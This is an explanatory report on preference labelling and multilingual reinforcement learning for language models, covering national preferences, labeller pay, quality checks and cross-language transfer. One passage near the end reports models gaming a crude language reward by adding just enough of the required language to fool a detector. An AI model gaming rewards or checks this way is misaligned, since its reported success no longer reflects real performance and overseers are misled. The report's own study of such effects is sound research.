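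The experiment does not show that African labellers are the reason, because everyone in it came from Africa or Southeast Asia, and Americans might have the same slight preference. It also didn't test "delve", because the researchers had removed abstracts containing the best-known AI words. In an earlier online study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) found signs that participants were already wary of the word.

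The 2024 paper also contains the most direct evidence against Hern's explanation. Juzek and Ward searched texts from many national varieties of English for 21 overused words and did not find them especially common in any variety. However, most varieties had only about a million words of text, in which a rare word like "delve" might occur a handful of times. Samples this small could easily fail to show a moderate difference between Nigerian and British usage.

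TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, the best-known account of OpenAI's Kenyan workers, reports that they labelled violent, hateful and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a detector for it. People often mention these workers when discussing whether labellers' countries matter, but the work described would not teach a chatbot to prefer one synonym to another.

The idea that models got "delve" from African labellers is therefore a guess. Researchers could test it cheaply by showing the same pairs of abstracts to people in Nigeria, Britain and the United States, and seeing whether the Nigerians like the suspect words more than the others do.

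### What can developers do when countries disagree?

Developers can weight the labels by country, train a separate reward model for each country or let users steer the model. The table gives rough estimates, based on the worked example, of how many people would get the answer they prefer under each approach.

| Approach | In country A | In country B |
|---|---|---|
| One pool, 90% from A | 70% | 30% |
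| One pool, equal weight for each country | 50% | 50% |
| A separate reward model for each country | 70% | 70% |
| Perfect steering by each user | 100% | 100% |

Weighting is the easiest option, since it needs no new labels, but here it only spreads the disappointment more evenly. It is also unreliable when one country has few labellers. Suppose the pool has 900 people from A and 100 from B, and each makes one choice. With equal weight for each country, the typical sampling error in the pool's preference is 2.4 percentage points. At β = 0.1, that is enough to move the model from an even split to 72 per cent for one answer. A larger β would reduce this effect, but it would also make the labels less influential in general.

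Separate reward models for each country do better when countries really differ. But they still don't reflect the views of the 30 per cent in each country who disagree with the majority, and each model has fewer labels to train on. Starting from a global reward model, as Oh and colleagues did, makes the shortage of labels less of a problem. The small gains with Tülu 3 suggest, however, that national reward models can add little on many questions.

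Steering a model with instructions avoids having to treat a country as if everyone in it thought alike, but it works unevenly. When Guo and colleagues asked models to play a role, Qwen's score on Chinese culture rose from 7.29 to 7.94, a larger gain than CARE's labels had produced, but Gemma's score on Arab culture fell from 5.33 to 4.07. In Agarwal's study, a similar instruction moved global models only part of the way towards Indian values.

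Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tried steering Llama with ten examples of preferred answers. This worked better when the preferred answers were chosen from deliberately varied sets, so having varied answers to choose from helps even if a developer never trains on the labels. But many users will never tell the model what they value, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences the model follows by default.

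## Do pay and incentives make the labels better?

Local labellers can pass on their preferences only if they read the answers before choosing between them, and the company that pays them can't see whether they do. Higher pay and bonuses improve some kinds of work, mainly tasks that people do better when they take more time. The gains in experiments are modest, and they were measured on jobs such as proofreading, not on judging a chatbot's answers.

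If a labeller earns 10 cents per comparison, taking a minute to read both answers carefully pays $6 an hour, while clicking at random every five seconds pays $72. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between labellers, warns that flat payments reward speed over accuracy and leave careful workers with very low hourly wages. It recommends basing hourly rates on measured completion times and paying more for harder items.

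Even carefully designed payment schemes may reward things other than accuracy. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, offered native speakers 50 to 70 cents for each exam question and answer, with higher rates for larger contributions. Contributors earned 5 cents more for each question they had to extract by hand, and another 5 or 10 per cent depending on how many subjects they covered. Someone who supplied 2,000 questions could earn up to $1,650, but each further thousand brought only $50. Pay did not depend on accuracy, so the team had to check quality separately.

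### How careless labels reach the model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat a careless label as a coin toss. With probability η the labeller reads the answers and gives a real preference, and otherwise picks at random. If p is the share of careful readers who prefer answer A, the share of labels that favour A is

q = η · p + (1 − η) / 2

If 80 per cent of careful readers prefer A to B and 20 per cent of the labels are chosen at random, 74 per cent of the labels favour A. A reward model trained on those labels learns to score A above B by ln(74/26), or 1.05, instead of ln(80/20), or 1.39. The table gives the same calculation for weaker and stronger preferences.

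| Careful readers who prefer A | Labels for A | True lead | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Random labels shrink the strongest preferences most, though they don't change which answer is ahead on average. If a fifth of the labels are random, the learned lead can't exceed about 2.2, however much people agree. Careless labelling could therefore do the most damage where nearly everyone rejects an answer, for example because it is dangerous.

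Random labels also waste money. For close comparisons, the information in n labels is roughly proportional to n · η², so a developer with η = 0.8 needs 56 per cent more labels for the same precision as one with η = 1. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports of more than 20 per cent noise in many preference data sets, although some of it may be real disagreement between people.

Buying more labels doesn't fix careless errors that follow a pattern. For example, a labeller in a hurry may always pick the longer answer, and the reward model then learns to score longer answers higher.

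### Checking a matter of taste

The usual way to catch careless work is to have an expert label a sample of the same items. This works badly when people legitimately disagree. If 70 per cent of careful people prefer A to B, two of them will agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and someone choosing at random will agree with either of them 50 per cent of the time. On such questions, it would take about 10,000 checks to tell a fully careful labeller from one who is careful four times out of five, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

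Real data sets also contain clearer comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, even on optimistic assumptions, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per labeller for three of four public sets. If a labeller produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

They suggest giving people some of the same questions twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. The chance of this is

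P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ) / 2

Here δ is how often even a careful labeller is so unsure that the second choice is a guess. With δ = 0.1, someone who is always careful repeats the answer 95 per cent of the time, and someone who is careful four times out of five does so 86 per cent of the time. About 100 repeated questions would be enough to tell them apart. The method doesn't penalise unusual tastes, which suits a project that hired local people because their tastes may differ.

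However, a labeller who always picks the longer answer is consistent and would pass. The paper supports the method with proofs and simulations based on existing preference data, not with a trial on paid labellers.

A company can also use golden questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers must be clear and that the questions must look like all the others. If labellers can spot the golden questions, they can work hard only on those.

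The team finds suitable questions by picking the comparisons on which an existing reward model has the highest confidence. They tested one such model on six preference data sets. They looked at the tenth of examples in each set with the highest confidence, and in most sets the model's choice matched the recorded one for over 90 per cent of these.

They then recruited 90 people through Prolific, an online platform, to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions. For half the participants these looked like ordinary comparisons, while for the others they included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1 to receive the bonus". Everyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The table gives average accuracy on the other seven questions.

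| Type of golden question | Got both right | Got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With a visible instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types picked out the more careful workers to some extent. But with 45 people in each half and seven questions per person, the 4-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. Since everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't show whether bonuses make people more careful.

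Two golden questions are too few to decide anyone's pay, because a labeller who tossed a coin for each answer would get both right a quarter of the time. With ten questions, the chance of getting them all right this way falls to about one in a thousand. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred.

Choosing golden questions with a reward model poses a particular risk for national projects. If the model has learnt American preferences, it may assign high confidence to an answer that most Indians would reject, and Indian labellers would lose their bonus for answering honestly. The team suggests having human experts check the final selection, and in a national project these experts should be local.

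### What a bonus contract can achieve

Both papers use the principal-agent model, which economists developed for situations where an employer can't observe effort. The company (the principal) announces how it will pay, and the labeller (the agent) then decides how careful to be:

labeller's benefit = G(w) − E(η)

company's benefit = μ(η) − w

Here w is the payment and G(w) is what the money is worth to the labeller. E(η) is the burden of the effort, which rises ever faster as the labeller approaches perfect care. μ(η) is what labels of that quality are worth to the company. The papers assume that labellers dislike risk, so they value a guaranteed £10 more than an even chance of £5 or £15.

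If the company could see η, it would pay for the level of care it wanted. But it sees only n checked answers, so pay depends partly on luck, and the company has to offer more to make up for the risk. The theorems describe how quickly this extra cost shrinks as the number of checks grows.

A bonus contract pays the labeller a base amount plus a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark. The company's loss, compared with seeing η directly, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Liu, Wang and colleagues proved this for simple pass-or-fail checks, and Liu, Cai and colleagues extended the upper limit on the loss to a broad class of tests.

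This is surprisingly slow. In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of checks. But here, as the test becomes more precise, the labeller can risk working closer to the pass mark, where bad luck still sometimes costs them the bonus.

If pay rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks faster than under a bonus. It falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and no other contract can improve on that rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 75 per cent under proportional pay and 58 per cent under a bonus. Companies may still prefer the bonus because it is simple and, as Liu, Cai and colleagues point out, a pass mark gives them firmer control over how much care the labeller takes.

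The theory assumes that labellers can work out the best response to a contract and that more effort always produces better labels. Experiments on crowd work show that the second assumption fails for some tasks.

### Does higher pay improve the work?

In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, did more tasks when paid more but did not do them better. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested four kinds of task on the same platform to see when money does improve quality. The base payment was $0.50, and workers could earn a $1 bonus for good work.

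| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling errors in an article | Yes | 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes | More correct answers |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | No | No significant effect |

The bonus helped only on tasks where spending more time was associated with better work. The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95.2 per cent of the words right. The speech was hard, with accuracy of 75.4 per cent, but the bonus apparently didn't help workers who couldn't make out an accent.

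In the proofreading task, giving everyone the extra dollar worked as well as making it depend on quality, but the conditional bonus cost less, with total pay averaging $0.97 per worker rather than $1.50. The risk of getting nothing also affected quality, since workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors when the team guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers on the platform treat all pay as partly conditional because a buyer can reject bad work.

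A five-cent bonus had almost no effect. Each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found, although the benefit levelled off. Workers did better when the bonus required them to find 25 or 75 per cent of the errors that others had found, but not when it required all of them, perhaps because some people gave up.

These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, but that changing the size between two successive tasks affected both. Ho and colleagues point out that every group in this study was offered a bonus, and that even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment.

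*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers. Such pay may suit questions with a right answer, but for preference labels it would reward people for reporting the majority's view instead of their own, making disagreement within a country look smaller than it is.

Clear instructions may help more than money. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023), 307 people judged whether building entrances in 100 photographs were accessible to wheelchair users. The group given detailed rules, for example that a ramp must have a handrail, had an average accuracy of 85.6 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for a group with less complete rules and 74.9 per cent for a group with only a general definition.

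Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus on top of a £4.50 base payment if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Offering the bonus raised average accuracy from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent. Within the groups, the effect was statistically significant only for people with the detailed rules. This fits Ho's finding, since extra effort helps little if people don't know what to look for.

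But part of the advantage of detailed rules comes from the experiment's design, because a researcher had used those same rules to decide the correct answers. Someone with only the general definition might reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. Detailed rules can also make preference labels more consistent by replacing the labellers' judgement with the developer's. That may be fine for deciding which Hindi pronoun is polite, but it defeats the purpose of asking Indians for their opinions.

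A developer could also spend the bonus money on more labels. Since information is roughly proportional to n · η², a bonus that multiplies the cost of a label by k is worth paying only if it multiplies η by more than √k. For example, a bonus that makes labels 20 per cent more expensive has to raise η from 0.8 to about 0.88.

By this measure, the bonus for labelling entrances was poor value. If all the errors came from coin tosses, the improvement in accuracy corresponds to a rise in η from 0.56 to 0.60, which adds about 14 per cent to the information. The bonus added about 44 per cent to the cost if two thirds of those eligible earned it. But this comparison assumes errors are random. When labellers share a bad habit, a bonus that breaks it could be worth more than any number of extra labels.

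Preference labelling probably lies somewhere between proofreading and transcription. A bonus could help when labellers have to check whether an answer gets the land law right, because checking takes time. Paying more may not change which of two condolence messages they choose as warmer, since that takes little time to decide. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at a fixed rate first and offering bonuses only if people who take longer do better work.

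### Labellers who ask a chatbot

A labeller can now save effort by giving the task to a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60 per cent had noticed them, perhaps because they are better at recognising such answers or because they have run more studies.

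It is hard to establish how many crowd workers use AI. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. The researchers surveyed mostly relied on an AI-like style or suspiciously fast work to spot AI answers, and no detection tool is reliable. Six of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI answers kept some in their data without marking them. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

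The survey covers written answers, like those that developers buy for supervised fine-tuning. A national project that pays for answers in natural Hindi may instead receive Hindi generated by a foreign chatbot. Preference labels are even harder to check for chatbot use, because a click has no writing style to examine.

The usual checks wouldn't catch this either. A good chatbot would get most golden questions right, especially if a reward model had chosen them, and it would probably repeat its answers more consistently than a person. Suppose 30 per cent of people in a country prefer answer X, while a popular chatbot always does. If a third of the labels come from that chatbot, 53 per cent of all labels will favour X, even though most people in the country don't.

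Such labels might not lower a model's test scores, but they would not measure what a country's own people prefer. In the CARE tests on Arab culture, GPT-4's labels worked about as well as native speakers' labels for two models.

Labelling in a supervised office makes it harder for workers to consult a chatbot unnoticed, and some researchers have moved labelling in-house for this reason. Office labelling costs more and limits the work to people who can get to the office, so the labels may represent the country less well.

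### Tired and distressed labellers

Liu, Wang and colleagues name exhaustion as a common cause of bad labels, but their model gives each person a single η, so it can't describe someone who is careful in the morning and clicks at random by evening. A company could measure this change by repeating questions at different times of the day.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress may change which answers people prefer, for example by making them favour replies that offer strong emotional reassurance. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias. As with labellers from different countries, the result would depend on who is in the pool, and a pool of mostly distressed people would teach the model to give the more emotional reply.

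The paper presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a proposed pilot study to test it, but no data of its own. The paper notes that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen harmful content, such as OpenAI's Kenyan workers. There is less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. It is plausible that labellers' distress affects a model's tone where the same workers move between the two jobs, but there is not yet enough evidence to conclude that it does.

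### Public money for labelling

China's National Development and Reform Commission (2025) and three other government bodies issued an industrial policy for data labelling in December 2024 and published it the following month. They want the industry to grow by more than 20 per cent a year on average until 2027. Three years of 20 per cent growth would make it 73 per cent larger.

The policy supports the industry in several ways:

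- Local governments are to develop labelling "bases", where companies and skilled workers are concentrated.
- Labelling companies can get tax relief for research and for high-tech businesses, as well as local vouchers for data, algorithms and computing power.
- Government departments are to buy labelling services and open more public data for labelling.
- Universities and companies are to train labellers, with professional standards and certificates.

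This support goes mostly to companies and institutions. The policy calls for national quality standards, but it sets no wage for labellers and doesn't tie subsidies to how accurate the labels are. It also covers far more than chatbots, including medicine, farming and self-driving cars. So a larger Chinese labelling industry won't necessarily produce better preference labels for Chinese language models.

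More recent plans put more weight on expertise and automation. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* for high-quality industrial data sets (draft, April 2026) proposes a register of industry experts who would help with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. It also promotes using models to suggest labels for people to correct, to check labels made by people, or to do both the labelling and the checking.

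If a model suggests the labels, workers on piece rates can save effort by accepting every suggestion. If models both label and check, no local person needs to be involved. That may be adequate for marking defects in photographs of machine parts, but it can't supply human preferences.

The draft also tells officials to avoid "homogenized, low-level redundant construction" as they expand from seven pilot cities. Too many labelling centres could hurt quality as well as waste money. If they compete for the same orders, each may alternate between busy and idle months. Trained workers would then leave, and their replacements would have to learn the rules in a rush when the next order arrived. The draft's support for flexible and part-time employment could make this turnover worse.

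The government issued the final plan on 3 June 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) lists "tackling annotation bottlenecks" as one of the six.

India has relied partly on volunteers. Bhashini, the government's programme for translation and speech technology, invites people to donate recordings, text and translations through its Bhasha Daan website. Volunteers have no financial reason to rush, but a project that depends on them can't easily control which languages they speak or which regions they come from.

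Karya, an Indian non-profit, instead pays people, many of them in villages, to record speech and label data on their phones. In 2023 it advertised a minimum of about $5 an hour, many times the local minimum wage, and promised workers a share of the proceeds if it resold their data. These terms are a strong answer to complaints about exploitation, but whether they also improve the data probably depends on the task. A native Marathi speaker won't pronounce a sentence better for more money, but good pay may attract speakers of less common dialects and keep them working longer, as Mason and Watts's results suggest.

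### From better labels to better models

None of these experiments trained a language model on labels bought under different payment schemes, so the link from pay to model quality is inferred by combining two findings. Pay and instructions can change how accurate labels are, and noisier labels make models worse. On the second finding, Liu, Wang and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 study by Yang Gao and others, in which models did worse at summarising and dialogue as the share of noisy preferences increased.

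A rough calculation suggests that a typical bonus has little effect on the finished model. The bonus for labelling entrances removed 1.9 errors per hundred labels, equivalent to about 4 fewer coin tosses per hundred. In the earlier example, that would reduce coin tosses from 20 to 16 per cent and raise the learned lead from 1.05 to 1.11. With β = 0.5 and two answers that start equally likely, the trained model would give the preferred answer 90 per cent of the time instead of 89. With no coin tosses, the figure would be 94 per cent.

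The effect could be much larger if better pay or supervision stopped a bad habit that labellers share, such as favouring long answers or copying a chatbot. But companies would struggle to detect this in their own models, because they usually mix labels from many people with labels from AI systems.

A direct test would not be very expensive. A national project could buy labels for the same 10,000 comparisons three times, once at a flat rate, once with a bonus and once in a supervised office. It could then train the same starting model on each set and have other native speakers compare the results without knowing which model produced them. Because flat-rate labels are cheaper, the project should also train a fourth model on as many of them as the bonus scheme's budget would buy.

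China may be in the best position to run such a test, since its 2026 draft already proposes judging data sets partly by how well they work in models. If China published those results along with what each labelling centre paid its workers, other countries would have their first large body of evidence on whether to subsidise labelling.

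## Does reinforcement learning in one language carry over to others?

Reinforcement learning in English usually improves a model's answers in other languages too. A country that builds on a foreign model can therefore keep much of that model's reasoning skill and many of its refusals. Training in the country's own language still helps, a little for French and a lot for Swahili. There is far less evidence about tone, politeness and harms that only local people would recognise.

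### Preference training in several languages

Cohere released Aya 23, a model with 8 billion weights that covers 23 languages, without any preference training. This let Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, add some and measure the effect. They used four sets of questions: 50,000 in English, 50,000 spread over five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese), 50,000 spread over all 23 languages, and 230,000 spread over all 23.

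During training, a Cohere reward model scored Aya's answers. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models with the original Aya on 200 new questions in each language. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Training questions | English | Average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | +9.0 | +7.5 |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | +25.0 | +18.6 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | +16.0 | +16.0 |
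| 230,000 in 23 languages | +18.0 | +16.4 |

English-only training helped the other languages almost as much as it helped English. Training on five languages worked better still, even in the 18 languages not used in training, where the model won 54.9 per cent of comparisons and lost 35.5 per cent. It also gave the best results in English, though part of that lead could be chance because there were 200 English questions. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from answers written in advance, carried over less well, with an average lead of 2.7 points when trained on English questions only.

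These results concern a general idea of a good answer, not what Turkish or Vietnamese people in particular prefer. A reward model supplied every label, and the people who wrote the test questions avoided anything specific to a place or culture.

A country could also borrow only the reward model. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them to improve answers in another. They tested this on summaries in six languages and chatbot answers in three. In the best pairings, people preferred the improved answers more than 70 per cent of the time.

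For summaries, the team also compared reward models borrowed from another language with ones trained on translated ratings. When the reward model only picked the best of several summaries, the borrowed models' picks won 58.8 per cent of comparisons on average and the other models' picks won 57.5 per cent. Google's PaLM 2 judged the comparisons.

A foreign reward model sometimes did better than a local one. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may overrate certain Spanish words, which a Spanish chatbot then learns to overuse. A German reward model is less likely to overrate the same words. Their evidence for this is weak, because word counts alone explained 65 per cent of the variation in scores when reward models judged their own language and almost as much, 63 per cent, when they judged another.

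### How well reward models read other languages

Reward models make more mistakes outside English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested how often they picked the answer marked as better in about 2,870 pairs of answers, translated from English into 23 languages. Ordinary reward models did over 8 per cent worse than in English on average, while chat models acting as judges did 3 per cent worse. One reward model based on Llama 3.1 scored 79.8 per cent in Spanish but 64.0 per cent in Hebrew; guessing would score 50 per cent in either language.

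Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by about 2 points on reasoning questions and by about 6 on chat and safety. However, the answer marked as correct is the same in every language. If Persian speakers preferred the other answer, a reward model that chose it would be marked wrong. A lower score in Persian could therefore reflect either a poor grasp of the language or a difference in Persian speakers' preferences.

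*CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion weights and a recent Qwen model, beat the scores from 2024. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges in English, Spanish or Basque and found that the skill carried over to other languages, but that judges still did best in the language they were trained in.

Some methods now use English preferences as a reference point for other languages. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) reports that a Mistral model's Indonesian answers scored an average of 0.81 with such a method, compared with −0.04 after ordinary preference training. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to winning about 70 per cent of comparisons. But the scores came from a separate reward model that may be biased towards English preferences, so Indonesian readers might notice less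 of an improvement.

### HelpSteer3

Preferences also carry over from other languages to English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from over 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. A fifth of the comparisons are in 13 languages other than English. Of these, 30 per cent are in Chinese and 2 per cent, or about 170, are in Indonesian. None are in Hindi, Arabic or Swahili.

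The collection is a poor record of national preferences. Labellers had to justify each choice in English, which excluded anyone who spoke only Korean. For each comparison, the team kept the three labels that agreed most, and it dropped the comparison if even those differed widely. This removed careless work, but probably also some honest disagreement.

The team trained one reward model on the English comparisons and another on the rest, then used each to train Llama 3.3 70B. The first three rows of the table show the reward models' accuracy, and the last two show the chatbots' scores.

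| Test | English labels | Labels in 13 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| JudgeBench | 73.7 | 69.4 |
| Arena Hard (62.4 before training) | 87.0 | 69.8 |
| WildBench (52.5 before training) | 60.0 | 55.5 |

In the hard pairs, the worse answer is longer or has more headings and lists. When a short correct answer was paired with a long wrong one, the reward model trained on English labels chose the correct answer 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for the other reward model. Yet the English labels produced the higher-scoring chatbot. The language models that grade Arena Hard and WildBench may also favour long answers.

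Language is only one possible cause of these differences. One company recruited the labellers for English and another recruited those for the other languages, and many of the questions came from different collections. The tests are also mainly in English, so they can't show whether Korean labels make a better Korean chatbot.

### Refusing harmful requests

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful requests and mark each as global or local. About a third were local, meaning that it takes local knowledge to see the harm in them. One example is asking why the Badjao, an indigenous people in the Philippines, shouldn't go to school. Anyone can see the harm in a global request, such as asking how many detergent capsules it takes to kill yourself.

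For training, the team took 50 global and 50 local requests from each of six of the languages. One model wrote variations on them, two models wrote answers, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. These examples made up 15 per cent of the training data. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning and preference training, again as judged by GPT-4. The starting figures are calculated from the reductions the team reports.

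| Safety examples | Local requests | Global requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 26 | about 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both kinds | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on either global or local harms clearly helped with the other. Global examples alone removed 59 per cent of the harmful answers to local requests. Local examples did better on both tests. This is harder to explain, since adding global examples to them made the results worse. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the three mixtures scored within two points of each other, so the advantage of local examples may not be reliable.

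After training on both kinds, harmful answers in French fell overall, but harmful answers to local requests became more common.

GPT-4 labelled fewer answers harmful than native speakers did. In a check, native speakers labelled 56.7 per cent of the starting model's answers harmful and 30.5 per cent of the trained model's, while GPT-4 labelled 30.8 and 14.4 per cent harmful. Training reduced the share of harmful answers by both measures, but if GPT-4 mostly overlooks local harms, the local column is too favourable.

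The training data covered all six test languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals learnt in English work in Hindi. Aakanksha and colleagues cite another study in which preference training in English reduced toxic text in other languages. The team needed only 50 locally written requests per language, which may be the more useful result for a country with little money.

### Why mathematics needs no local labeller

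17 × 24 is 408 in every country, so a program can provide verifiable rewards without knowing anything about the user.

The most common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model has nothing to learn from.

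The problems still have to make sense in the local language. Developers usually translate them from English, and if a translation changes a number, the program rewards a wrong answer. *Translate-R1* (2026) explains that language models are poor at spotting such errors in languages they barely know. It therefore translates the problem back into English and has a model compare the result with the original.

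National documents can also provide material for reinforcement learning. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) removes a passage from a text and asks the model to pick it out from several options. A ministry could use this method to make checkable questions from its laws without paying people to write them.

### Why models drift into English

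A reward for correct answers does not depend on the language the model reasons in. Suppose a model reasons in English in one out of ten attempts at a Ukrainian problem, and in Ukrainian in the rest. It gets the problem right 60 per cent of the time when it reasons in English and 30 per cent when it reasons in Ukrainian. If training simply taught the model to imitate its correct attempts, the odds of it reasoning in English would double each round. After five rounds, it would reason in English 78 per cent of the time.

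*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports this in small models trained on school mathematics that GPT-4o had translated. The table gives accuracy and the share of words in the question's language, both as percentages.

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 0.3 |
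| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3 | 74.6 | 94.2 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 8.3 |

According to the paper, the models that drifted into English improved because they reason better in English. Qwen's results fit this explanation well, since it gained 32 points in the language it stopped using and 5 in the one it kept using. Llama's results fit less well, since it gained 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai. Drifting into English is therefore not the only way to improve.

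Training on harder problems makes the drift away from Korean worse. After training on easy Korean problems, 94 per cent of Qwen's words on the easy test were Korean. When the training also included hard problems, only 14.5 per cent were.

### Rewarding the user's language

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model trained only on rewards for correct answers and correct format. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning mixed English and Chinese. For the next version, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

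R_language = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance and made the reasoning easier to read. One weakness is that DeepSeek adds this reward to the others, so when the target language is Chinese, a wrong answer reasoned entirely in Chinese earns as much from accuracy and language combined as a correct answer reasoned entirely in English.

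In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) avoided this by giving a language bonus only for correct answers, worth half the reward for correctness. They trained nine models with up to 8 billion weights on puzzles and mathematics in 11 languages. For each model, they compared a bonus for reasoning in English with one for reasoning in the language of the question. The bonus for English led to scores 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or Chinese.

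That loss is much smaller than in earlier work. According to Dobler and colleagues, *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found losses of over ten points in some cases, with little or no training in the languages concerned. In *MET* (2026), forcing a small Qwen model to reason about moral questions in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points. After training, the model reasoned in the user's language about 90 per cent of the time and scored 1.23 points higher than the original. But the training also taught the task, so reasoning in the user's language may still have lowered the score.

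Part of the remaining gap comes from how models use their own reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated models' Swahili and Telugu reasoning into English and gave it back to them. The models usually answered more accurately with the translation than with the original, although the content was the same.

A crude language reward is also easy to cheat. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes models that reasoned largely in English and Chinese and added just enough of the required language to satisfy an automatic detector. DeepSeek's reward, which measures the share of words in the required language, is harder to cheat this way than a yes-or-no test.

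### How much reasoning carries over

Dobler's team also measured transfer directly by training each model in one language and testing it in all of them. The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, on new examples of the training tasks for models trained with the bonus for English reasoning.

| Tested in | Trained in English | Trained in the tested language | Trained in all 11 |
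|---|---|---|---|
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 |

Training in English improved French scores 85 per cent as much as training in French did, but improved Swahili scores only 54 per cent as much as training in Swahili did. The advantage of local training was smaller on kinds of task that were new to the models, where Swahili scores rose by 5.9 points after English training and 7.4 points after Swahili training. Much of the benefit of training in Swahili therefore seems to come from practising particular tasks in that language, not from better reasoning in general.

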